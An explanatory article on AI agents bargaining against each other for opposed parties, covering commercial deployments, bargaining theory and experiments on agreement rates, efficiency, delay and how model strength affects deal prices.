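# What happens when AI agents negotiate against each other for opposed parties

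## What does it mean for one AI agent to do better than another in a negotiation?

An AI negotiating agent is a program that bargains on someone's behalf. It makes offers, replies to offers and, if its user allows, closes the deal. The person or firm it bargains for is its principal, and the goals and limits the principal sets, such as a budget, are its mandate. Today's agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so they negotiate in ordinary written language. An agent may face a person or a second agent (the counterpart) with its own principal. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* distinguishes this role from three others, in which AI coaches a negotiator, supports a team or mediates between the parties.

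Two agents with opposed mandates cannot both win on price, but which one did better depends on the measure used. An agent can get an excellent price whenever it closes a deal and still earn less than a softer rival because many of its negotiations fail.

Automated negotiation predates language models. In the 1990s researchers wrote the agents' tactics by hand. In 1998, for example, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published formulas that set the next offer from the time left and the other side's behaviour (recounted in Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*). Researchers later ran such programs against each other in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, whose organisers expect to hold several leagues in 2027, including one for agents that manage a factory's supplies. Language models changed who could build a negotiator. From 2023 researchers put general-purpose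 models into bargaining games without hand-written tactics, and entrants in the MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) wrote instructions in plain prose.

### Who uses negotiating agents now

The best-known commercial users are large buyers. MIT Sloan (2026) named Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies whose AI agents already handle supplier deals at scale, but did not identify who bargains for the suppliers. People bargain for Walmart's suppliers, and almost certainly for Maersk's.

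Walmart automated one side of its supplier negotiations with a system from Pactum, a company that Martin Rand and two partners started in 2019. Rand wanted to take the human out of "at least one side" of the bargaining (Fortune, 2021). Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* describes a chatbot that negotiates with human suppliers. Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because the extra buyers would have cost more than they brought in. *Negotiating with a robot*, from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, also describes human suppliers, and a system limited to things like office supplies and shopping carts. The scope has apparently widened since then, as Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart's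 AI settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval.

Walmart has claimed that its AI negotiation programme reached deals with about 68% of the suppliers it approached and saved 3% on average, according to Lidovky.cz's 2023 article *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, which cited Bloomberg. The programme began in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so these figures are weak evidence about language-model agents and no evidence about two agents negotiating against each other.

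Maersk, the shipping company, used Pactum's software to agree terms with local truckers a couple of weeks before a ship reached port. In FreightWaves' *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations*, Rand recalled that the big trucking companies then asked him, "Can you put a bot on our side as well?", so they probably didn't have one. Revilla and Saenz report that a human expert at Maersk still approves the final agreement.

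Vodafone is a less clear example of AI agents negotiating with each other. In July 2021 it launched an in-house platform on which suppliers answer requests and negotiate contracts. Its procurement chief, Ninian Wilson, said in Efficio's *AI in procurement* that suppliers already use AI to write their responses, and that the exchange is "becoming AI-to-AI communication". But a sales manager who drafts with a chatbot still decides what to offer. TelcoTitans' *Battle of the bots* reports that Wilson and his counterpart at BT forecast bots negotiating for both sides when the technology matures.

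Vendors give similar accounts. In *The Two-sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, Keelvar claims that most of its customers now run autonomous sourcing on the buyer's side; it had earlier described negotiation between machines as the endgame. Duvo.ai, a European company, answers suppliers' price proposals for retailers and calls in a human when a supplier gets angry or rejects too many offers. Its chief executive told Modern Retail (*AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors*, 2026) that nobody should expect full autonomy.

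In November 2023, the British legal-software company Luminance announced that its AI had negotiated a contract between two opposing parties without human intervention, which it claimed was a world first (Luminance, 2023). The demonstration in the BBC's *Can AI cut humans out of contract negotiations?* used two laptops, one for Luminance's general counsel and one for a customer's. Both ran Luminance's product, and the contract was a non-disclosure agreement, which has no price in it.

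AI agents that shop for consumers mostly don't haggle. In October 2026, Walmart announced tools that let assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini search its catalogue and buy within a customer's spending limit (The Indian Express, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*). Those agents see the same prices as human shoppers, according to Exame's *US$ 5 trilhões em jogo* (2026).

In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets one agent find another, hand it tasks and negotiate with it. Albayaydh and Zhao report that more than 150 organisations have adopted it, and they cite PayPal's merchant workflows as a live deployment in which agents negotiate. The protocol governs how messages travel but doesn't ensure that the resulting bargain is efficient or fair. Almost all the evidence on how opposed agents fare against each other comes from experiments.

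### How a language-model agent bargains

In a simple experiment reported in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model long since replaced, haggle over a single item.

Each copy got written instructions before the first message. The seller was told that it had an item to sell, that it should be "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational", and that it should get the highest possible price but never go below a set minimum. The buyer's instructions were the same, except that it was to buy the item at the lowest possible price and never go above a set maximum. The worst price a side would still accept is called its reservation price. In the basic version of the experiment, neither agent knew the other's reservation price.

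At every turn the model wrote a short strategy and then a message. The software passed on only the message, which could be an offer, an acceptance, a rejection, a counteroffer or an end to the conversation. The agents alternated until one of them accepted or ended the conversation.

In one run, the seller's minimum was $1,000 and the buyer's maximum was $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000 and came down to $1,500 when the buyer refused. The buyer countered with $1,000, then raised its offer to $1,050 when the seller refused. Accepting would have given the seller a gain of $50. The seller noted in its private strategy that the offer was acceptable but that a higher price might be possible, and asked for $1,200. The two eventually reached a deal, but if the buyer had left in response to that request, the seller's agent would have lost its principal a sure $50 by trying for more.

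In early trials, the agents treated the minimum price as a target and made concessions on it. Deng and colleagues then revised the instructions to say repeatedly that the limit was absolute, after which the agents very rarely broke it. A limit stated only in a prompt is less binding than one enforced in code, which can block an offer that violates it.

### Measuring a sale

The running example is one sale in which the seller's cost is $60, the item is worth $100 to the buyer, and they agree on a price of $85.

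Any price in the bargaining range, between $60 and $100, leaves both sides better off than no deal. The total gain from the deal, called the surplus, is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, or $40. It is the same at every price in the range, because the price only moves money from one side to the other. At $85 the seller gains $25 and the buyer $15, so the seller's share of the surplus is 25/40, or 62.5%, and the buyer's is 37.5%. For price p, cost c and value v, the seller's share is (p − c)/(v − c). Deng and colleagues subtract one half from this share, so zero is an even split and a positive score means the seller got more. The $85 sale scores 0.125.

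Surplus share describes only the deals that close. If a seller's agent holds out for $95 and half its buyers walk away, it takes 87.5% of the surplus in each deal but averages $17.50 per negotiation. An agent that always closes at $80 averages $20. Comparing agents therefore also requires reporting the agreement rate (the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal) and counting each impasse (a negotiation that ends without a deal) as a gain of zero.

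Efficiency is a joint measure of the fraction of the possible surplus that the two sides realised. Over many negotiations, Deng and colleagues divide the total realised surplus by the total possible surplus, so losing a large deal lowers efficiency more than losing a small one. For example, if one sale has $40 to gain and another has $4, and only the larger closes, the agreement rate is 50% but efficiency is 40/44, about 91%.

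A higher agreement rate is not always better, either. If the buyer values the item at $50 and it costs the seller $60, there is no bargaining range, and the right outcome is an impasse because any deal would hurt at least one side. Even when a range exists, a deal can fall outside it. In the running example, a buyer's agent that agrees to $105 leaves its principal $5 worse off than with no deal.

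All of these measures require knowing both sides' private numbers. Walmart's 3% saving is a change in what Walmart pays, and converting it into a share of the surplus would require knowing the suppliers' costs. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the costs and values themselves.

### What economic theory predicts

To judge whether a 62.5% share is a good result for the seller, we need some idea of what a capable bargainer should have obtained. Economists have studied that question since the mid-20th century.

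John Nash proposed an answer in 1950 without modelling any haggling. He laid down four conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet:

- No other available agreement would make one side better off without hurting the other.
- Sides in identical positions gain equally.
- The units in which one measures each side's satisfaction make no difference.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing.

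The only rule that satisfies all four is to pick the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. In the example, that product is (p − 60)(100 − p), which peaks at a price of $80, where it equals 20 × 20 = 400. At $85 it is 25 × 15 = 375. The theory assumes that both sides' preferences are known and that the parties could also settle on a lottery between agreements. The $80 result also assumes that both sides value money in proportion to its amount, so that neither is more afraid of losing the deal, and that neither has anything to fall back on.

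Each side's fallback affects which price counts as even. If the seller has a firm offer of $70 from someone else, its reservation price rises to $70 whatever its cost. The product of the two sides' gains becomes (p − 70)(100 − p), which peaks at $85. The $85 price that looked like a win for the seller is then the even outcome, and a test that ignored the outside offer would overstate the skill of the seller's agent.

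Ariel Rubinstein reached nearly the same result in 1982 by modelling the offers themselves. One side proposes a price and the other accepts or refuses. After each refusal they switch roles, with no limit on the number of rounds. A gain that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction d of the same gain now, so if d = 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents today. Both sides know the cost, the value and each other's d, and both play their best response at every stage, so neither can gain from a threat it would not carry out.

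The solution takes a few lines. Let x be the share of the surplus that goes to whichever side is proposing. If the responder refuses, it becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth dx now. The current proposer has to offer dx and no more, and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − dx, so x = 1/(1 + d).

For d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 1/1.9, or 52.6%, of the surplus, which is $21.05 out of $40. The price is $81.05 if the seller proposes first and $78.95 if the buyer does, and the responder accepts at once. As the loss from delay shrinks, d approaches 1 and the price approaches Nash's $80.

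Unequal patience has a much larger effect than going first. When the proposer has discount factor a and the responder has b, the proposer's share is (1 − b)/(1 − ab). A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 who opens against a buyer with 0.8 gets 71.4% and a price of $88.57. If the two discount factors are swapped, the seller still opens but gets 35.7% and a price of $74.29.

Language models have no built-in discount factor. Deng and colleagues told some agents to be patient and told others that they were busy and should close quickly, even at a slightly worse price. They then used Rubinstein's formula to measure the agents' behaviour, working backwards from the agreed prices to the discount factor d that would have produced them.

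Rubinstein's bargainers agree immediately because they have nothing to learn about each other. Bargaining is harder for agents that do not know each other's limits, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983. They considered one buyer and one seller of a single item, who both care only about their expected gain in money. Each knows its own value or cost but only the probabilities of the other's possible values or costs. The two numbers are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Under these conditions, if taking part is voluntary and no outsider pays a subsidy, no procedure, whether haggling, sealed bids or a mediator, can complete every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

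The obstacle is that a buyer gains by pretending to value the item less, and a seller gains by pretending that it costs more. Sometimes these pretences prevent a deal that both wanted. Giving each side the full surplus as a reward for honesty would remove the incentive to pretend. In the running example, that would take $80, $40 for each side, but the deal creates only $40.

The amount lost depends on how likely different values and costs are. When both value and cost are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, completing every worthwhile trade would yield an expected surplus of 1/6. The best possible procedure completes a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, and yields 9/64, or about 84% of that surplus. Only 56% of the worthwhile trades go through, but each lost trade would have yielded less than 1/4.

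Sealed bids can reach this optimum if the price is set halfway between them, as Chatterjee and Samuelson showed in the same year. In their equilibrium, with values and costs between $0 and $100, the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus $25. A buyer with a value of $100 bids $75, a seller with a cost of $60 asks for $65, and they trade at $70. If the buyer's value is only $80, it bids $61.67 and there is no trade, even though the buyer's value is $20 more than the seller's cost.

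So an impasse does not prove that either agent bargained badly, because agents with private information will sometimes fail to agree even when both bargain well. The ceiling of 27/32 is also specific to that pattern of odds and to bargainers who exploit what they know. Two language models that readily concede until they meet could realise more than 27/32 of the surplus, but a counterpart that does not concede could easily exploit either of them.

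### Deals with more than a price

Everything so far concerns a single price, where a dollar more for one side is a dollar less for the other. Negotiation scholars call this distributive bargaining. Most contracts also cover delivery dates, payment terms, quality or length, and the two sides seldom care equally about each one. Bargaining over these terms is integrative, because the parties can increase the surplus as well as divide it if each gives way on what matters less to it. Vaccaro and colleagues call this log-rolling.

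Suppose the seller in the running example can also offer fast delivery, which costs the seller another $5 and is worth another $15 to the buyer. The possible surplus then rises from $40 to $50. With fast delivery and a price of $95, the seller gains $30 and the buyer $20, each $5 more than at $85 without it. But the seller's share of the surplus falls from 62.5% to 60%, so anyone who ranked agents by share alone would rate the seller's agent lower for the deal that earns its principal more. If the agents never discuss delivery and settle at $85, they capture only $40 of the possible $50, an efficiency of 80%.

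Many experiments score such deals in points. Albayaydh and Zhao define efficiency as the total value of the agreed outcome to all sides, divided by the highest total that any outcome could give. This assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone. Suppose a landlord and a tenant are negotiating the length of a lease and the moving-in date. The landlord puts 80 points on the length and 20 on the date, and the tenant does the reverse. If their agents split both issues down the middle, each side gets 50 points and the result looks fair. If each agent instead fully concedes the issue its principal cares less about, each side gets 80.

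## Do two AI agents reach agreement, and how much value do they lose on the way?

When a profitable deal exists, two language-model agents usually reach one. They lose value mainly by bargaining for too long and by settling on poorly chosen terms. Weaker models also sign contracts that cost the parties they represent money.

The most detailed evidence comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents in a simulated supply chain and compared the results with what two perfectly rational bargainers would have achieved.

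### The supply-chain experiment

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it to consumers for $60. They take turns making offers on the number of units and the total payment, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

With high demand, the best order is 80 units. Demand will sometimes fall short, so the buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them, for $4,561. The units cost $2,400 to make, which leaves a surplus of $2,161. With low demand, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is $961. A profitable deal therefore exists in every negotiation, and both agents have enough information to know this. That makes agreement easier than in Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting.

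In the main experiment, Liang and Xu ran every combination of demand (high or low), first offer (from the buyer or the seller) and four patience settings. Patience here means the discount factor from Rubinstein's model. In one setting, both sides had a factor of 0.9. In the other three, one side kept 0.9 and the other was less patient, with the buyer at 0.7, the buyer at 0.4 or the seller at 0.4. Each agent's instructions included both discount factors.

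That makes 16 combinations, and Liang and Xu ran each one 15 times with each of nine models, for 2,160 negotiations. Every model negotiated against a copy of itself, which is called self-play. The nine models were a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. OpenAI and Google have since released newer flagships.

The benchmark for rational play is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, based on a 2015 analysis by Feng, Lai and Lu. In it, each side makes its best move given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs correctly after every offer. A high-demand buyer wants to appear to be a low-demand one, because the seller would then ask for less money. If the buyer opens, the size of its order reveals its demand and the seller accepts at once. If the seller opens, it proposes a contract that only a high-demand buyer will accept. A low-demand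 buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer that ends the bargaining in round two. Averaged over all the conditions, rational bargainers need 1.25 rounds.

### Agreement, delay and contracts that lose money

In Liang and Xu's study, the agents agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average. When the researchers subtracted the value lost to delay, efficiency fell to 66.2%.

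| | Agreement rate | Rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | none |

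If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in round three keeps 81% of its value. Delay alone used up between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how patient each agent was.

That loss is partly due to how the experiment was set up. Two agents exchange offers in seconds, and no firm loses a tenth of a contract's value in that time. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test, and it is more realistic for a firm whose managers must approve each offer. When Liang and Xu removed patience from the instructions, the agents bargained for longer (4.02 rounds instead of 3.39) and were about as efficient as before.

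Where delay matters, the most capable model is not always the best choice. Qwen3-Max realised 98.7% of the surplus but took 3.75 rounds, more than any other model, and kept only 50.8% after the charge for delay. Google's older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was equally efficient before the charge, but it took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%, the highest share of any model.

Much of the extra bargaining resulted from the sellers' opening offers. Buyers who made the first offer proposed close to the right quantity, averaging 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Sellers who opened proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two. A contract for 60 units would realise about 83% of the possible surplus with a high-demand buyer and 62% with a low-demand one, so both types of buyer have reason to make a counteroffer. A rational seller would instead have proposed a contract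 aimed at one type of buyer and learned from the response.

The agents lost 4.6% of the surplus before any charge for delay. Most of that loss came from contracts that set the wrong quantities but were otherwise sound, and about a quarter came from failed negotiations.

Contracts that leave one side worse off than no deal barely affect that total, but they matter a great deal to the principal who has to honour them. Both agents had instructions to refuse any such contract. GPT-4o-mini nevertheless agreed to such a contract in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 2.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The other two baseline models are not, but they are also the oldest of the nine models, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

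Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers. In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, a buyer had agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in. This is probably because the buyer's calculation is harder. A seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30, while a buyer has to allow for units it won't sell. A high-demand buyer that forgets this will expect 80 units to bring in $4,800 and may agree to pay $4,700 for them. Its true expected revenue is $4,561, so its expected loss is $139.

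### How the agents divided the surplus

When GPT-5.2 negotiated against itself, the buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and the seller got the rest. The buyer's share was 53.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 91.4% for Qwen3-Max. Averaged over the three tiers, buyers got 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The order stayed the same when the agents could exchange only numbers.

Patience moved the division of the surplus in the direction that theory predicts, but not nearly as far. When the buyer was impatient (0.4 against the seller's 0.9), the rational benchmark for its share was about 13%, but the language-model buyers got 40.2%. When the seller was the impatient one, the benchmark for the buyer was about 91%, and the language-model buyers got 70.9%. Liang and Xu calculate that their conditions and model tiers explain only 15% of the total variation in the buyer's share,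 so single negotiations remained hard to predict. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation. The calculation leaves out which company made the model.

An agent's patience is set by a number in its instructions, the discount factor, so a principal can misstate it. Liang and Xu tested principals whose true discount factor was 0.9 against a counterpart whose discount factor was also 0.9. As sellers, all nine models did best on average when the instructions gave the true number. As buyers, five of the nine did better when the instructions understated the principal's patience.

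A model's share in self-play is a poor guide to how it will do against other models. From self-play alone, we can't tell whether GPT-5.2's 37.9% means that it is a weak buyer or a strong seller. Liang and Xu therefore also ran 1,440 cross-play negotiations, in which the three flagships faced each other in both roles. All 1,440 ended in a deal. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus, with the self-play results on the diagonal.

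| | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini 3 Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller: GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Seller: Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Seller: Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

As a buyer with unchanged instructions, GPT-5.2 got a share of between 37.9% and 66.4%, depending on which model was selling. Against the weaker GPT-5-mini, it got 52.3%. Liang and Xu call a model's bargaining advantage "relational, not intrinsic" because its share depends on the counterpart as well as on the model itself. Qwen3-Max looks like a superb buyer in self-play largely because it is such a poor seller. Its sales were also less efficient, at 91.9% with GPT-5.2 buying and 94.0% with Gemini 3 Pro buying. When those two models sold to Qwen3-Max, efficiency stayed above 98%.

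The results can be explained without any special interaction between particular pairs of models. If each model gets one fixed score as a buyer and another as a seller, adding the buyer's score to the seller's reproduces all nine figures in the table to within three percentage points. The results are therefore also consistent with each model having a stable level of skill in each role, though three models are too few to settle the matter. Either way, a firm choosing an agent needs to test it in the role it will play, against counterparts other than itself.

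Averages can also mislead when the models faced different opponents. Liang and Xu rank Gemini 3 Pro strongest in cross-play, with 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. But its buyer average includes games against Qwen3-Max, a weak seller that Qwen3-Max itself never faced as a buyer in cross-play. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, Qwen3-Max got 59.1% as a buyer and Gemini 3 Pro got 54.3%.

### A trading game with humans and Bayesian agents

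Language models did much worse in a game that gave them less information. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, had groups of three players trade coloured chips. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values, between 10 cents and $1, for the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90 cents, both gain when the first gives it to the second for a green chip. The players take turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals in all, and cannot talk.

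The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games for real money. They then repeated the games from the same starting positions with language models, and again with Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this one game. These programs keep a list of the values the other players might have. After each acceptance or refusal, they remove the values that don't fit it, and they propose the swap with the highest expected gain.

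With three colours, the Bayesian agents realised 80% of the possible surplus, OpenAI's GPT-4o 62%, the humans 59% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 42%. Adding a fourth colour lowered all the scores, but the overall pattern stayed the same. With two colours, the Bayesian agents again scored highest, but their lead over GPT-4o and the humans was not statistically significant.

GPT-4o and the humans reached similar totals through different kinds of swaps. In the three-colour game, people's accepted proposals earned the proposer $1.21 on average, and the proposer received about as many chips as they gave away. GPT-4o's accepted proposals earned it only 44 cents, and it gave away almost 1.8 chips for each chip it received. The Bayesian agents' accepted proposals earned them $3.17. Other players often refused the Bayesian agents' proposals, but the proposer lost only a turn and learned something about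 the others' values. The Bayesian agents also benefited from accepting any swap that gained them something when responding to others' proposals.

The three populations never played each other, so the game measures how much surplus each kind of group created, not which kind of player would beat another. This matters most for GPT-4o, because when one copy gave away too much, the gain went to another copy and still counted towards the group's total. Against a Bayesian agent, the same generosity would probably have left GPT-4o's principal much worse off.

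The language models in this comparison date from May 2024, more than two years ago, and the study did not test current flagships. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and both did worse than GPT-4o. About 90% of the two smaller models' proposals swapped one chip for one other chip, which adds very little value even when both sides gain.

Model age only partly explains why efficiency was 62% here and 95% in the supply chain. Liang and Xu's agents knew almost everything about each other, and the seller had only two possibilities to consider. The chip traders knew only the range in which the others' values lay, and each could make at most three proposals.

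### Do agents split evenly out of fairness?

In both experiments, the language models avoided lopsided results that a harder bargainer would have sought. This may reflect a norm of fairness, or a calculation that a generous offer is more likely to succeed. The ultimatum game is a simple way to study this question. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses, in which case neither gets anything. If both players care only about money, the responder should accept any positive amount and the proposer should offer almost nothing. In experiments, people typically offer 40% to 50%.

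In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the game with sums from $10 to $10,000. GPT-5 mini came closest to the textbook prediction, offering 7.5% of the sum on average. Gemma 3 27B offered 23%, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 33% and Llama 3.3 70B 44%. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B offered more than they kept, at 62% and 68%. All but GPT-5 mini are open models that the researchers ran on a consumer laptop, and they are far weaker than the agents a large company would use.

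The strongest evidence against fairness as the motive is that two models offered a much smaller share when the stakes were higher, even though an even split is as fair with $10,000 as with $10. By Araujo and Uhlig's fitted estimates, when the DeepSeek model played for itself against another AI, its offer fell from 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. Gemma's fell from 50% to about 5%. GPT-5 mini's offers were low at every stake.

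The models' written explanations are consistent with this. The models often mentioned fairness, but usually as a way to get the offer accepted, and they kept using the word when the stakes had changed and the split was no longer even. Such explanations are weak evidence of what produced an offer. Some were also wrong about the game, for instance calling it zero-sum, although both players get nothing if the offer is refused.

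If the models are calculating, they often do it badly. Advising a person on what to offer an AI is the version of the game closest to an agent working for a principal. In that version, the DeepSeek model recommended offering about 10% at every stake. When Araujo and Uhlig asked the same model for the lowest share it would accept from a person, its answers ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the stake. A copy of the model would therefore have refused all of its offers, and the principal would have earned nothing. GPT-5 mini similarly lost 96% of the attainable payoff because most of its offers were below even its own tiny minimum. Gemma's recommended offer rose from 0% at $10 to about 86% at $10,000, which neither fairness nor calculation would explain.

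Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite makes them too generous. That would explain the models that offered more than half, but not the DeepSeek model and GPT-5 mini, whose advice failed because it was too stingy. The researchers collected offers and minimum shares separately and calculated the refusals from them, so no two models actually played each other.

### Knowing what the other side wants

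Supply contracts and ultimatum games leave little room for log-rolling, which means trading concessions across terms. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a Salesforce study, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents often have trouble finding such trades even when they know each other's priorities.

Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, warranty and interior. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random for every negotiation. They scored each side's result from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. In some negotiations, they gave one or both agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted and advice on how to exploit it.

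When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. These averages cover only completed deals, and the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. If an impasse counts as zero, the buyer's score barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.56, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. In a rerun with DeepSeek-R1, having the list again failed to help the seller and the buyer again did better, though impasses did not become more common.

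The agents had understood the list. By the middle of the negotiation, over 70% of what an informed buyer wrote in its private reasoning about the seller's main priorities was correct. But the agents didn't go on to ask for something in return. When an agent moved towards what it believed the other side wanted, its own most important terms typically stayed the same or got worse. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who hadn't. The first price mentioned predicted the final price far better than either side's priorities did.

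To see how much value this loses, suppose the agents in the running example have agreed on $85 but still have to decide on a warranty and fast delivery. The warranty costs the seller $4 and is worth $12 to the buyer. Fast delivery costs the seller $9 and is worth $3 to the buyer. With neither extra, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $15.

The buyer asks for both the warranty and fast delivery. A seller's agent that knows the buyer's priorities should offer the warranty only if the buyer gives up fast delivery. The seller then gains $21 and the buyer $27, for a total of $48. An agent that simply grants both requests leaves the seller with $12 and the buyer with $30, for a total of $42. The total is $6 lower because fast delivery costs the seller $9 and is worth only $3 to the buyer. A good agent would also have charged for the warranty. At a price of $91 with the warranty and slow delivery,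 the seller gains $27 and the buyer $21, so both are better off than with neither extra.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to teach the agents this habit. Before every offer, each agent had to write down something to concede, something to demand in return and the package that combined them. The packages looked sensible one at a time, but they didn't build on each other. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance for its old car. The seller replied by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000, which reopened the term the buyer had just tried to trade for. Among informed agents, the template brought deals no closer to the best available contracts, and the share of negotiations ending in impasse rose from 13% to 20%.

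## Does the side with the stronger model get the better deal?

In most tests, the side with the stronger model gets the better deal. The clearest evidence comes from two experiments published in April 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a market in which agents traded its employees' belongings for real money. A Yale-led group ran 15,000 simulated negotiations between five models from different companies. In both experiments, the strongest model got better prices and closed more deals. But a model's general ability only partly predicted how well it bargained.

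### Anthropic's office market

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco were each given a budget of $100 and let Claude agents buy and sell for them (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each person's answers into written instructions for their agent.

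The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat program. Software called on them in random order, and at each turn an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in once trading began, and the agents didn't check deals with their principals.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed. Anthropic revealed which run was real (one of the all-Opus runs) only after participants had filled in a survey, and they then handed over the goods.

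In the real run, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. To measure the model's effect, Anthropic compared how the same person did with Opus and with Haiku in the mixed runs, and what the same item sold for across all four runs. The intervals below are derived from Anthropic's p-values and give the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

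| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.1 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | −0.2 to +13.5 points |

The price effects are large relative to the median price of $12, but the estimates are imprecise. The effect on the chance of a sale is not statistically significant. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

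If a buyer and a seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects almost cancel, and the price rises by an estimated 23 cents. On price alone, then, a better model moves money from the other side to the side it represents, and the main reason to pay for one is that the other side may already have one.

The extra deals could be more valuable, because each one can create new surplus. Two more deals per person is also a big difference when participants averaged about five each in the real run. But the agents shared one market, and an Opus agent may have got to a good item before a Haiku agent did. The real run, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer deals than the average of the other three (186 against 199), so there is no clear sign that better agents increased total trade. Completed deals are also not always good ones. In the real run, one agent bought its principal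 a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Some of the price advantage may come from better opening prices and competition among buyers rather than from haggling. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby for $40 and came down to $35. An agent facing a single counterpart can't attract competing bids. Anthropic acknowledges that its price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

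The penalty for using a weaker agent also varies with the setting. An extra $2.45 is about 12% of the average price in Anthropic's market. In simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than they would have with equally capable ones, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*.

### Did people notice that they had the weaker agent?

The side with the stronger model apparently doesn't get a better deal. Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

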